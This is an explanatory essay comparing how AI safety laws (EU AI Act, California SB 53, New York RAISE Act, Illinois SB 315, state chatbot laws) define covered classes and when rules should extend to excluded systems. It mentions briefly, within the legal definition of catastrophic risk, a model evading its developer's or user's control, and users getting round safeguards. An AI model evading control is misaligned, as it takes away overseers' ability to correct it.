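# When safety rules for one class of AI system should extend to others

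## What it means to write a safety rule for one class of AI system

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require the people who build or run artificial intelligence systems to test them, publish facts about them, report accidents or avoid certain uses. Most apply to a defined group of systems. California has a law for developers of very large models, twelve American states have laws on companion chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements, other than bans, on systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit. A rule's covered class is the set of systems, models or developers it applies to. Its excluded class is everything it leaves out, whether by definition, numerical threshold or express exemption.

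### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how inputs turn into outputs. A system is the working product built on a model. It adds an interface, standing instructions, filters, and often a memory of earlier conversations or a connection to other software. The same model can run inside a homework tutor, a customer service desk and a companion app. The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines an AI model as "a component of an information system".

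The distinction decides who has to comply. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a model it licenses from a large laboratory. New York's main law on advanced models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), applies to firms that train such models. Companies that only license other developers' models or build applications on them are not "frontier developers" under the act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The small company therefore has no obligations under the RAISE Act, but it is an "operator" under the chatbot law, which applies to any business that provides a covered companion to a user. The laboratory has to comply with the RAISE Act, and with the chatbot law only if it also offers a chatbot of its own.

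The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, according to their capabilities (European Parliament's research service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated 2026).

### Ways to draw a class

Lawmakers can sort AI by the technique it uses. China's first two binding AI measures came close to this, according to O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. One covered recommendation algorithms, which select what a user sees, and the other covered deep synthesis, which uses training data to generate new content such as deepfakes. The recommendation rule also focused on particular applications of the technique: spreading information, setting prices and dispatching workers.

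Laws on the most advanced models usually classify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold in several American laws is 10^26, or a hundred million billion billion operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is popular because it is easy to measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But lawmakers are worried about risk, and compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

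A law can also name the capability directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 described models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. It then set 10^26 operations as a provisional test until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. In the EU, a general-purpose model falls into the class with "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes such capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, but the European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the class on other grounds, including its number of users. Under the state laws, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

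A safety rule can classify AI systems by what people use them for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's account of the law, lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan among its high-risk systems. The same model in a video game would normally carry none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Companion chatbots are harder to classify by use, because people can also come to use a general assistant for companionship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found three approaches in American bills. California's definition depends on whether a system can simulate a social relationship. The definition in a 2025 New York law depends on the system's behavior, such as remembering a user between sessions or starting emotional conversations. Under the GUARD Act, a federal proposal, the classification would depend on whether the company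 designed or marketed the product for companionship.

Finally, a law can sort by developer, usually by size. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses a compute test and a revenue test to create two classes, one inside the other. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Two developers could therefore train equally powerful models but have quite different duties because one earns less.

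New York and Illinois now use the same two tests. The Illinois statute is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's statute is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An earlier version identified large developers by compute, but the 2026 amendment replaced that with the revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The current text exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

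Laws that cover the same class can impose different duties. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

A minimum driving age shows how a rule for any class can go wrong. Its purpose is to keep dangerous drivers off the road, but the law uses age because age is easier to measure in advance than danger. The rule is over-inclusive because it stops sixteen-year-olds who would drive safely, and under-inclusive because it doesn't stop reckless forty-year-olds. Raising the age to twenty-one would stop more dangerous drivers, but also more careful ones. A legislature can reduce one error by changing the age, but this increases the other. To reduce both,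 it needs a better measure of danger, such as a driving test, which costs money.

The frontier laws have the same structure. All three target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The test for coverage includes none of these criteria and is based instead on numbers of operations and dollar amounts. The laws therefore cover a huge model with no dangerous abilities but not a smaller one that could help someone make a pathogen.

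When California's legislature passed SB 53, it wrote in the findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In Illinois, critics of SB 315 worried that the bill would cover too many companies. CNHI's news report *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* says that an opponent named Kudon warned that smaller companies adapting existing models could fall within the definition.

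Definitions based on use can also cover too much or too little. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The Rest of the West* that California and Washington define chatbots by what they are capable of, so their laws could cover tutoring systems and coaching assistants whose main purpose is something else. Many bills try to avoid this by exempting customer service or workplace tools, but each exemption makes it unclear how to treat products that do several things at once. There is also disagreement about whether any of these definitions can last as the technology changes.

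### Three forms of extension

Extension means bringing an excluded class under a rule. Legislators can do it by adding a class, lowering a threshold or removing an exemption.

The EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. In 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ninth ban, on the class of systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The ban took effect on December 2 that year.

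The clearest example of a power to lower a threshold is in the AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP figure in response to technical change. If the Commission cut the figure to 10^24, models trained with less compute would also be presumed to pose systemic risk. California chose a slower procedure. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the legislature would have to change the statute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

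Exemptions often cover products that were already on the market when a rule took effect. This is called grandfathering. One of the AI Act's transparency duties for systems that generate content took effect in August 2026, but certain providers whose systems were already on the market had a grace period until December 2, 2026. The duty now applies to those older systems too.

A rule's coverage can also change without an extension. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If that forecast is right, the law will cover many times more models with no change to its wording. Coverage can also shrink, as it did when New York's switch to a revenue test reduced the number of developers that owe the fuller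 set of duties.

### Horizontal and vertical rules

Lawmakers also choose whether to cover many kinds of AI in one law or write a law for each. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan call a single comprehensive law "horizontal" and a law for a particular application or type of AI "vertical". They describe the AI Act, then still a draft, as leaning horizontal and China's early regulations as leaning vertical. The American state laws are vertical by this definition, since each covers only frontier models or chatbots.

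Even a horizontal law treats some classes of system differently from others. The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, and most uses of AI fall into the lowest, where the law imposes no binding duties. In practice, horizontal and vertical laws differ in how they extend to a new class. Under a horizontal law, regulators can place a new application in an existing tier whose duties are already known. A government that relies on vertical laws generally has to write another one, though it can fit the duties closely to the harm. China's deep synthesis rule, for example, required consent from people whose faces or voices a provider manipulated, which would make no sense for a recommendation algorithm.

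O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan concluded that neither approach works alone. A single law cannot state specific requirements for every application, so the EU left much of the detail to technical standards bodies. Unconnected laws are expensive to follow and enforce, a problem China reduced by requiring developers to file their algorithms in a shared registry under both measures. They thought vertical rules might also become building blocks for a broader regime.

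### Where present laws draw their lines

The table shows the laws as of December 2026, including those that have passed but do not yet apply. The row on companion chatbots relies on *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's newer chatbot law has its own row because it covers more products. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Chinese rows cover only the first two measures.

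| Law | Line drawn by | Covered class | Extra or heaviest duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systems | Use | Nine banned practices; high-risk uses; uses with transparency duties; the rest unregulated | High-risk uses, from December 2027 or August 2028 | European Parliament; European Commission |
| EU AI Act: models | Capability and compute | General-purpose models | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | *Legal Considerations* |
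| California SB 53 | Compute, then revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute, then revenue | Same, with an exemption for university research | Revenue above $500 million | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute, then revenue | Same as California | Revenue above $500 million; yearly audits from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
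| Companion-chatbot laws, 12 states | Use | Mostly human-like bots that sustain a relationship; in five states, any bot that simulates human conversation | Minors, in ten of the states | Tobey and colleagues |
| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Technique and use | Generative AI that converses in natural language and adapts to the user, with exceptions such as customer service | Twelve kinds of feature banned for minors | New York State Senate |
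| China: recommendation algorithms | Technique and use | Algorithms that spread information, set prices or dispatch workers | No price discrimination or excessive workloads | O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan |
| China: deep synthesis | Technique | Algorithms that generate new content | Consent for altered images and voices | O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan |

### The question and three answers

During the Illinois debate, Iwry, a commentator quoted by CNHI, called SB 315 a positive development but a low baseline. He asked whether such laws would be "a springboard toward stronger, more mature forms of AI governance" or would lock in modest standards for the long term. The same uncertainty applies to every law in the table that covers one class and leaves others for later. Each raises the question of when, if ever, its safety rules should extend to the systems it now excludes.

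One approach is to start with the class of AI system that seems most dangerous or best understood, and extend the rules as evidence and experience accumulate. A second is to write a horizontal rule, which covers every AI system from the start, and vary the duties with the risk. A third is to attach rules to particular uses, to the harms that result or to the companies responsible, rather than to classes of AI system.

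## The case for starting with one class and extending later

People who want to start with one class of AI system rely on four claims. A few systems carry most of the severe risk. Only a few companies build these systems, and they can afford to comply. Regulators learn better from a small group of companies than from thousands at once. And a legislature will pass a narrow law where it would reject a broad one.

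### The frontier-first argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for starting with the most capable models. Its 24 authors, who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use had reached that level, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

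They gave three reasons for treating these models differently from most other AI. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A developer who trains a model to predict text may not find out what else it can do until months after release. Rules for hospitals, banks and other sensitive users would miss much of this danger, because it can come from anyone with access to the model. Second, safeguards are unreliable. Users keep finding ways around them, and a developer cannot guard against an ability it doesn't know about. Third, models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model's weights in February 2023, users posted them online within a week. A regulator who waits until a model causes harm may be unable to recall it, so the rules have to apply during development.

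The original proposal covered only frontier models, but it did not imply that governments could leave other AI alone. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, such as software that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit those models better. They suggested a compute threshold as an initial test for which models to cover, and expected to refine it. They wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing AI systems, and that frontier regulation should be "one part of a broader policy portfolio".

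Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject for two Washington think tanks in 2023, pointed out that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Most of the requirements that workshop participants discussed were not ready to become law. Nobody had agreed on a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and agencies had too few people who understood the technology. Toner and Fist therefore proposed starting with a registry, in which developers would tell the government about their largest models, the tests they ran and the results. Officials could later turn the better tests into requirements.

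The spread of models both supports this argument and complicates it. In March 2023, a month after Meta announced LLaMA, Stanford researchers used it to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. If abilities spread to cheap copies that fast, severe risk does not stay in the class where it began. The usual answer is that new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so supervising those models gives a government early warning. That is a good reason to start at the frontier, but the warning is useful only if the government can then act on the copies, either by extending the rules or by using other laws that cover them.

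### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California is the usual example of a narrow law passing after a more ambitious one failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have imposed strict mandates on advanced AI systems, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and the following year he signed SB 53.

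*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the academics Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), took no position on any bill but supported much of the staged approach. It favored matching each company's duties to the risk it creates and the resources it has. It also argued that disclosure would cost developers little, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. For incident reporting, it recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, which officials could widen as they learned, because overly broad criteria in other fields had sometimes made useful reports hard to find. It cited as a precedent California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats emerged.

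Bommasani and Singer's recommendations informed the final text of SB 53, although the legislature did not follow all of them. The experts had warned against using a company's size to decide coverage, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They had also advised against relying on compute alone. SB 53 nevertheless relies on compute and revenue. The legislature responded to the problem of small companies with a finding that it might need to legislate again later. This follows the frontier-first argument but leaves the later extension as a possibility.

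The comparison between the two bills is weaker evidence for narrow laws than it first appears, because SB 1047 was also narrow. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bills differed most in how demanding their duties were, going from strict mandates to publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. California's experience therefore suggests that bills with lighter duties pass more easily, but it doesn't show whether covering fewer companies also helps a bill pass.

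Other states provide better evidence. After several years of debating sweeping AI bills, state lawmakers turned in 2026 to rules for particular uses, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. The change centered on chatbots, and concern about children drove much of it. Broad laws can still pass, however. The EU has one, and Colorado enacted a duty of care for companies that use algorithms to make important decisions about people.

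### Google's proposal to separate frontier harms from familiar ones

By 2026 some defenders of narrow frontier laws still argued for starting with one class but no longer promised to extend the rules later. The most detailed example is Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026). Google argues that frontier AI threatens national security, while widely used AI causes social and economic problems, and that the two need "different regulatory regimes".

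Google wants Congress to consider creating a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Any company that develops a frontier model would become a member. Google accepts 10^26 operations as a placeholder threshold for frontier models until experts can replace it with a test of whether a model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

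Members would publish a safety framework and confirm, before each major release, that they had followed it. They would also hire independent auditors every year. At first the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own procedures. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, the auditors could test the models against them. The FARO would be an institution designed to carry out Toner and Fist's idea of learning from a small group.

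Google sees no need for a new regulator for AI systems below the frontier. It wants officials to apply existing law, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, and to amend that law where it falls short. But it does ask for some new federal rules for these systems. Chatbots would have to remind children that they are not people, avoid game-like rewards that encourage heavy use, and interrupt conversations about self-harm with crisis resources. Generative AI services would have to watermark their output.

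In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation), Maldonado makes a similar case for keeping frontier laws narrow. She argues that covering models with no catastrophic potential imposes "a compliance tax" and makes an exceptional set of rules less focused. She would leave discrimination and surveillance to laws on how people use AI. She would also redefine the frontier regularly, so that the law covers newer models as the technology advances but always applies to only a small number.

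In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that Google's division directs lawmakers' attention to dramatic threats and away from gradual ones. Existing law usually depends on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank applicants, assign shifts, monitor staff and recommend dismissals. Each decision may be small and lawful, but together they change how much power the employer has. Gondwe argues that by the time anyone sees the pattern, the employer may depend on the software and the workers may have little ability to challenge it. His objection is a prediction, since he gives no actual case in which existing law failed in this way, but it matters here because the case for extending later depends on timing.

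### The timing argument

Google ends its proposal with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). He thought societies could manage the problem by choosing technologies that remain easy to change and by learning quickly from small mistakes.

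Economists have studied the same choice as a question of when to act. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observed that two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on this timing. Companies cannot recover money spent complying with a rule that proves unnecessary, which favors waiting, but society cannot undo some kinds of damage, which favors acting now.

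A two-period example shows how this works for AI. Suppose a legislature has regulated one class and is deciding whether to extend the rule to another class now or one period later. Extending it costs companies $60 million at either time and prevents all further harm. There is an even chance that the excluded class is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $40 million of harm in the first period and $120 million in the second, when more people use it. If it is safe, it will cause no harm. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether the class is dangerous.

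Extending the rule now costs $60 million for certain. If the legislature waits, it accepts an even chance of $40 million in harm, or $20 million on average. It then extends the rule only if the class is dangerous, which adds an average of $30 million. Waiting costs $50 million on average and is the better choice, because half the time the legislature avoids extending the rule unnecessarily.

Now suppose companies spend the first period building these systems into their products, so that a later extension costs $100 million instead of $60 million. The average cost of waiting rises to $70 million, and the legislature should act now. The two choices break even when a later extension costs $80 million, so an ordinary Collingridge problem that raises the cost of changing course by one-third is enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

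In Pindyck's own example, a conventional calculation showed that immediately adopting a $2 billion pollution policy would produce a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years, and adopting it only if pollution proved costly, was better by $87 million. When he assumed that the pollution cleared at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, adopting the policy immediately was better by $162 million. He also found that more uncertainty about the cost of pollution, with the same average, made waiting more attractive. In his model, society adopts the policy later if pollution proves costly, so greater uncertainty mainly increases the money it saves by not adopting it if pollution proves less costly.

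Both examples assume that information arrives with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a technology that people also learn about by using it, where greater use cannot be reversed. The company in their model may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They proved that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which uses the latest evidence to cap how far the company can scale up the technology in each period. Their model has no separate classes of system, but it suggests that lawmakers could limit how fast companies expand the use of an excluded class until it is better understood, instead of regulating it fully or ignoring it.

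### Which class should come first

Supporters of a staged approach disagree about where to begin. Anderljung and colleagues would start with models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Many state legislators have started with chatbots that children use. Several states have also acted on mental health. Illinois, Nevada and Utah, for example, prohibit AI from providing therapy independently.

The four claims that support frontier-first rules do not fit chatbots well. Many companies offer chatbots, including small ones that license someone else's model, and a chatbot doesn't need an advanced model to harm a child. Toner and Fist conceded part of this point in 2023, when they wrote that many harms, including discrimination and disinformation, do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. The case for starting with chatbots is that the harm is familiar and legislators can agree on it.

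The timing argument supports acting early in both cases, but for different reasons. Where chatbots are already harming children, legislators gain little by waiting for proof of a problem. With catastrophic risk, the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should therefore accept modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Waiting makes most sense for a class between these two, where the harm is uncertain, limited and likely to show up soon.

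New York, California and Illinois cover both starting points, each with a frontier law and separate rules for some chatbots. Google would also cover both, but would create a new regulator only for frontier models.

### Whether a later extension is politically possible

Pindyck's model and the two-period example both assume that society can act later if the news is bad, and this assumption matters more than any of their numbers. A real legislature might learn that an excluded class is dangerous and still fail to extend the rule, because companies lobby against it or voters have lost interest.

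Suppose that in the two-period example extension still costs $60 million, but the legislature extends the rule with probability *q* once it knows the class is dangerous. The average cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is then 80 − 30*q*. This is $50 million if extension is certain, as before, and $80 million if it is impossible. Waiting is better than acting now only if *q* is above two-thirds.

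The chance may not be so high. Some supporters of a narrow law, including Google and Maldonado, want it to stay narrow, so the coalition that passes the first law may split over the second. An early definition can also become the standard one, as the frontier laws show. New York's original act covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The 2026 amendments dropped these models and adopted California's language, according to Maldonado, and a draft federal bill uses the same threshold. Illinois went further than California, but it did so by requiring audits of developers already in the class.

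Similar problems occurred with older technologies. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program infected between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The courts convicted him, but the weaknesses he exposed remained, and by the time the internet became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues also note that weak federal regulation of tobacco overrode stronger state measures. A modest first law can thus prevent a better one if it also takes away other governments' power to act. The histories of medicine, chemicals, aviation and finance are a fuller test of whether promised extensions happen.

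Defenders of the staged approach reply that passing the first law makes later extension more likely. Toner and Fist described an office running a model registry as a "seed crystal" from which a larger regulatory capacity could grow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as the things a government needs to control a technology. A narrow law can supply some of the first three before anyone proposes extending it. Other governments can also use it as a draft. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

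The reply is more convincing about staff than about evidence. Officials who have learned to read a safety test or investigate an accident can use those skills on another class of system. But they would learn little about hiring software or a small company's companion app from a registry of frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues offer a partial solution. They would require reports from developers but also accept voluntary reports from users, so the system could receive complaints about products the law does not yet cover.

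In the two-period example, the case for waiting depends on evidence as much as on votes. Suppose the legislature has only a chance *s* of finding out whether the excluded class is dangerous. If it doesn't find out, extending the rule in the second period costs as much as the average harm it prevents, so waiting gains nothing. The average cost of waiting becomes 80 − 30*qs*, and waiting is better only if *qs* exceeds two-thirds. With an 80 percent chance of finding out and an 80 percent chance of then passing the extension, *qs* is 64 percent, so the legislature would do slightly better to cover the class from the start.

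## The case for covering every AI system from the start

A legislature that doubts it will ever extend a narrow rule has a reason to cover every AI system now. Supporters of such a horizontal rule accept unequal burdens. The law would cover both a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants, but the filter's maker might have no obligations, while the hiring program's maker would have to test it, document it and allow for human oversight. If the filter proved dangerous, a regulator could move it to a stricter tier without a new law.

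The result of the two-period example changes if the law can cover a class of systems before imposing the full duties on it. In that example, extending the full rule immediately cost $60 million. Waiting cost $60.8 million when *s*, the chance of learning whether the class is dangerous, and *q*, the chance of then extending the rule, were both 80 percent. Suppose the law already covers the class, so a regulator can impose the full duties without a vote, and *q* rises to 95 percent. Waiting then costs $57.2 million, less than extending the full rule immediately. If companies also have to register their systems and report accidents, at a cost of $2 million, *s* might rise to 95 percent too, and the total would fall to about $54.9 million. On these numbers, the legislature does best by covering the class at once and postponing the expensive duties.

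### The European Commission's five options

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the AI Act, compared five ways of regulating AI with a baseline of no new AI law. It assessed how well each would protect safety and fundamental rights, give companies legal certainty, improve enforcement and prevent conflicting national laws. It also considered cost, consistency with other EU policies, and proportionality, meaning whether a law would impose more than its purpose required.

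| Option | Systems with binding duties | Commission's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | None, unless the provider chose to join | Barely better than no law |
| Separate laws for particular sectors or uses | Only the uses each law names | Partly better on all four aims; cost-effective |
| Horizontal law graded by risk | High-risk uses; a few bans; light transparency duties for some other systems | Better on all four aims; cost-effective |
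| Graded horizontal law plus voluntary codes of conduct | Same as the graded law | Preferred |
| Horizontal law with equal duties | Every AI system | Most protective, but disproportionate and not cost-effective |

The Commission accepted that separate laws would probably reduce risk better in the cases they covered, because lawmakers could fit the duties to each use. But people would get no new protection from other AI systems, and legislators would usually act only after a problem had caused concern. Separate laws might define AI differently and could impose inconsistent duties on a system subject to several of them. The authorities enforcing them would have no common body to help them cooperate. Making separate laws could also take a long time. The Commission listed 19 existing product-safety laws, covering goods from toys to trains, that lawmakers might have to revise.

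The gaps were likely to be widest in protecting fundamental rights. The EU already had safety laws for lifts and medical devices, and lawmakers could add AI requirements to those inspections. Software that screens job applicants or welfare claims had no comparable inspection system, so lawmakers would have to write a new law for each use or find an existing one to amend.

The Commission believed that imposing the same duties on all AI would protect people most fully, but would cost up to €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for a law limited to high-risk uses. It expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications to be high-risk. Much of the extra money would have been spent on systems, such as industrial software, that posed little risk and did not depend on public trust.

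Under the preferred option, the Commission could extend the heavier duties by adding uses to the high-risk list after assessing the impact and consulting widely, and companies would have time to adapt. The Commission would consider how widely people used a system, what harm it had caused, whether that harm was reversible, whether people could opt out, and whether existing law gave them a remedy. A company whose system had no listed use would therefore know in advance the criteria for adding one and the duties that would follow.

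These ratings were officials' judgments, published in support of their own proposal, and the Commission could not estimate what separate sector laws would cost. One of the proposal's four aims was to stop EU countries from passing conflicting laws, an aim that matters less in a country where only the national legislature regulates AI.

The Commission also conceded that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, partly because nobody had a system for monitoring it. Its plan only partly fixed this. Many high-risk systems would appear in a public database, but the makers of low-risk systems would not have to register them. Regulators would have to learn about those systems from market surveys and supervised trials of new products. In terms of the two-period example, the proposal raised *q* for low-risk systems but did much less for *s*.

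### Gaps in the first draft

Rights groups wanted the law to go further and ban several uses of AI, including social scoring, predictive policing, border control and decisions about welfare benefits. More than 60 organizations signed an open letter to the Commission. The Commission proposed to ban general-purpose social scoring by public authorities but rejected the other bans, because it thought that requirements for transparency, accuracy and human oversight would protect people enough. Both sides agreed that the law should cover these systems but disagreed about which tier of rules should apply, which matters as much to the people affected as whether the law covers the systems at all.

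The draft law was meant to cover all AI, but it had a different kind of gap in that it in effect excluded general-purpose models. It assigned duties by intended use, so a model with no particular intended use did not count as high-risk. If a company built hiring software on such a model, the company would have to comply with the law, but the model's developer generally would not.

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued against this exemption in an April 2023 brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. Two of them ran the AI Now Institute, a research organization, which announced the brief under the title *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The brief had 57 other signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

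Gebru and colleagues argued that some risks arise when a developer collects data and trains a model, and that these risks carry over to every product built on it. A model may reproduce prejudices in its training data, or memorize phone numbers and medical documents. A company that adapts the model for hiring usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot fully correct these faults. If the law applies only to that company, the developer can profit from the product without sharing responsibility for it. Many of the developers were large companies with the money to test their models, while their customers varied much more in size.

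The EU's national governments had proposed some duties for developers but exempted those who "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues thought developers would escape responsibility by adding a standard disclaimer. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data. They also opposed limiting the new duties to chatbots and image generators, because less famous models, such as those that officials adapt to allocate welfare benefits, can also do serious harm.

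The Mozilla Foundation, in *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, also called the omission of general-purpose AI a major loophole for some of the world's largest technology companies. ALLAI, a Dutch organization, argued in *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models* that these models should meet a higher standard. EU lawmakers eventually added duties for their developers.

The brief was less definite about what developers should have to do. Gebru and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate general-purpose models, and warned that narrow tests could become a box-ticking exercise. They wanted standard documentation first, followed by broader scrutiny. Like Toner and Fist, they wanted developers to disclose information before regulators settled on tests, but they would have applied this requirement to many more developers.

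### The argument from a single political opportunity

A legislature that has spent years on one AI law may not want to write another, so anything it leaves out of the first could stay out for a long time. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, thought major structural changes were already politically unlikely because EU institutions had put so much effort into the draft. The institute expected the act to become a model for other countries and wanted to improve on it, or perhaps reject it, before it became entrenched.

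The evidence for this argument is thin. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a modest first law could make stronger rules seem normal, or could persuade people that the government had already dealt with the problem. The post reports no clear evidence for either effect.

Passing a broad law is also risky when lawmakers expect only one chance, because any mistakes in it would last. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warned that a horizontal law for a fast-changing technology is unlikely to hold up unless legislators can amend it. Lawmakers in this position therefore need to let regulators update the law themselves, as the Commission proposed for its high-risk list.

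### A model of safety rules along the supply chain

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study what happens when a regulator covers only part of an AI supply chain. One company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.

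The regulator first announces the minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer. Finally, they sell the product and share the revenue. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the safety of the finished product. Suppose the generalist brings the model to level *g*, the specialist brings the product to a final level *f*, and the generalist receives a share *d* of the revenue. Their profits are:

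- generalist: *df* − *g*²
- specialist: (1 − *d*)*f* − (*f* − *g*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it.

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until another unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which happens at (1 − *d*)/2. The generalist can predict this and does best by adding *d*/2. The two amounts add up to 0.5 however the companies divide the revenue. With an equal split, each adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

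Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the companies would have reached anyway, and leaves the generalist alone. The specialist must meet this floor even if the original model has no safety work at all, so the generalist can spend nothing and leave the specialist to pay for everything. The specialist's costs then rise to 0.2401, but its revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. Because the generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, it stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

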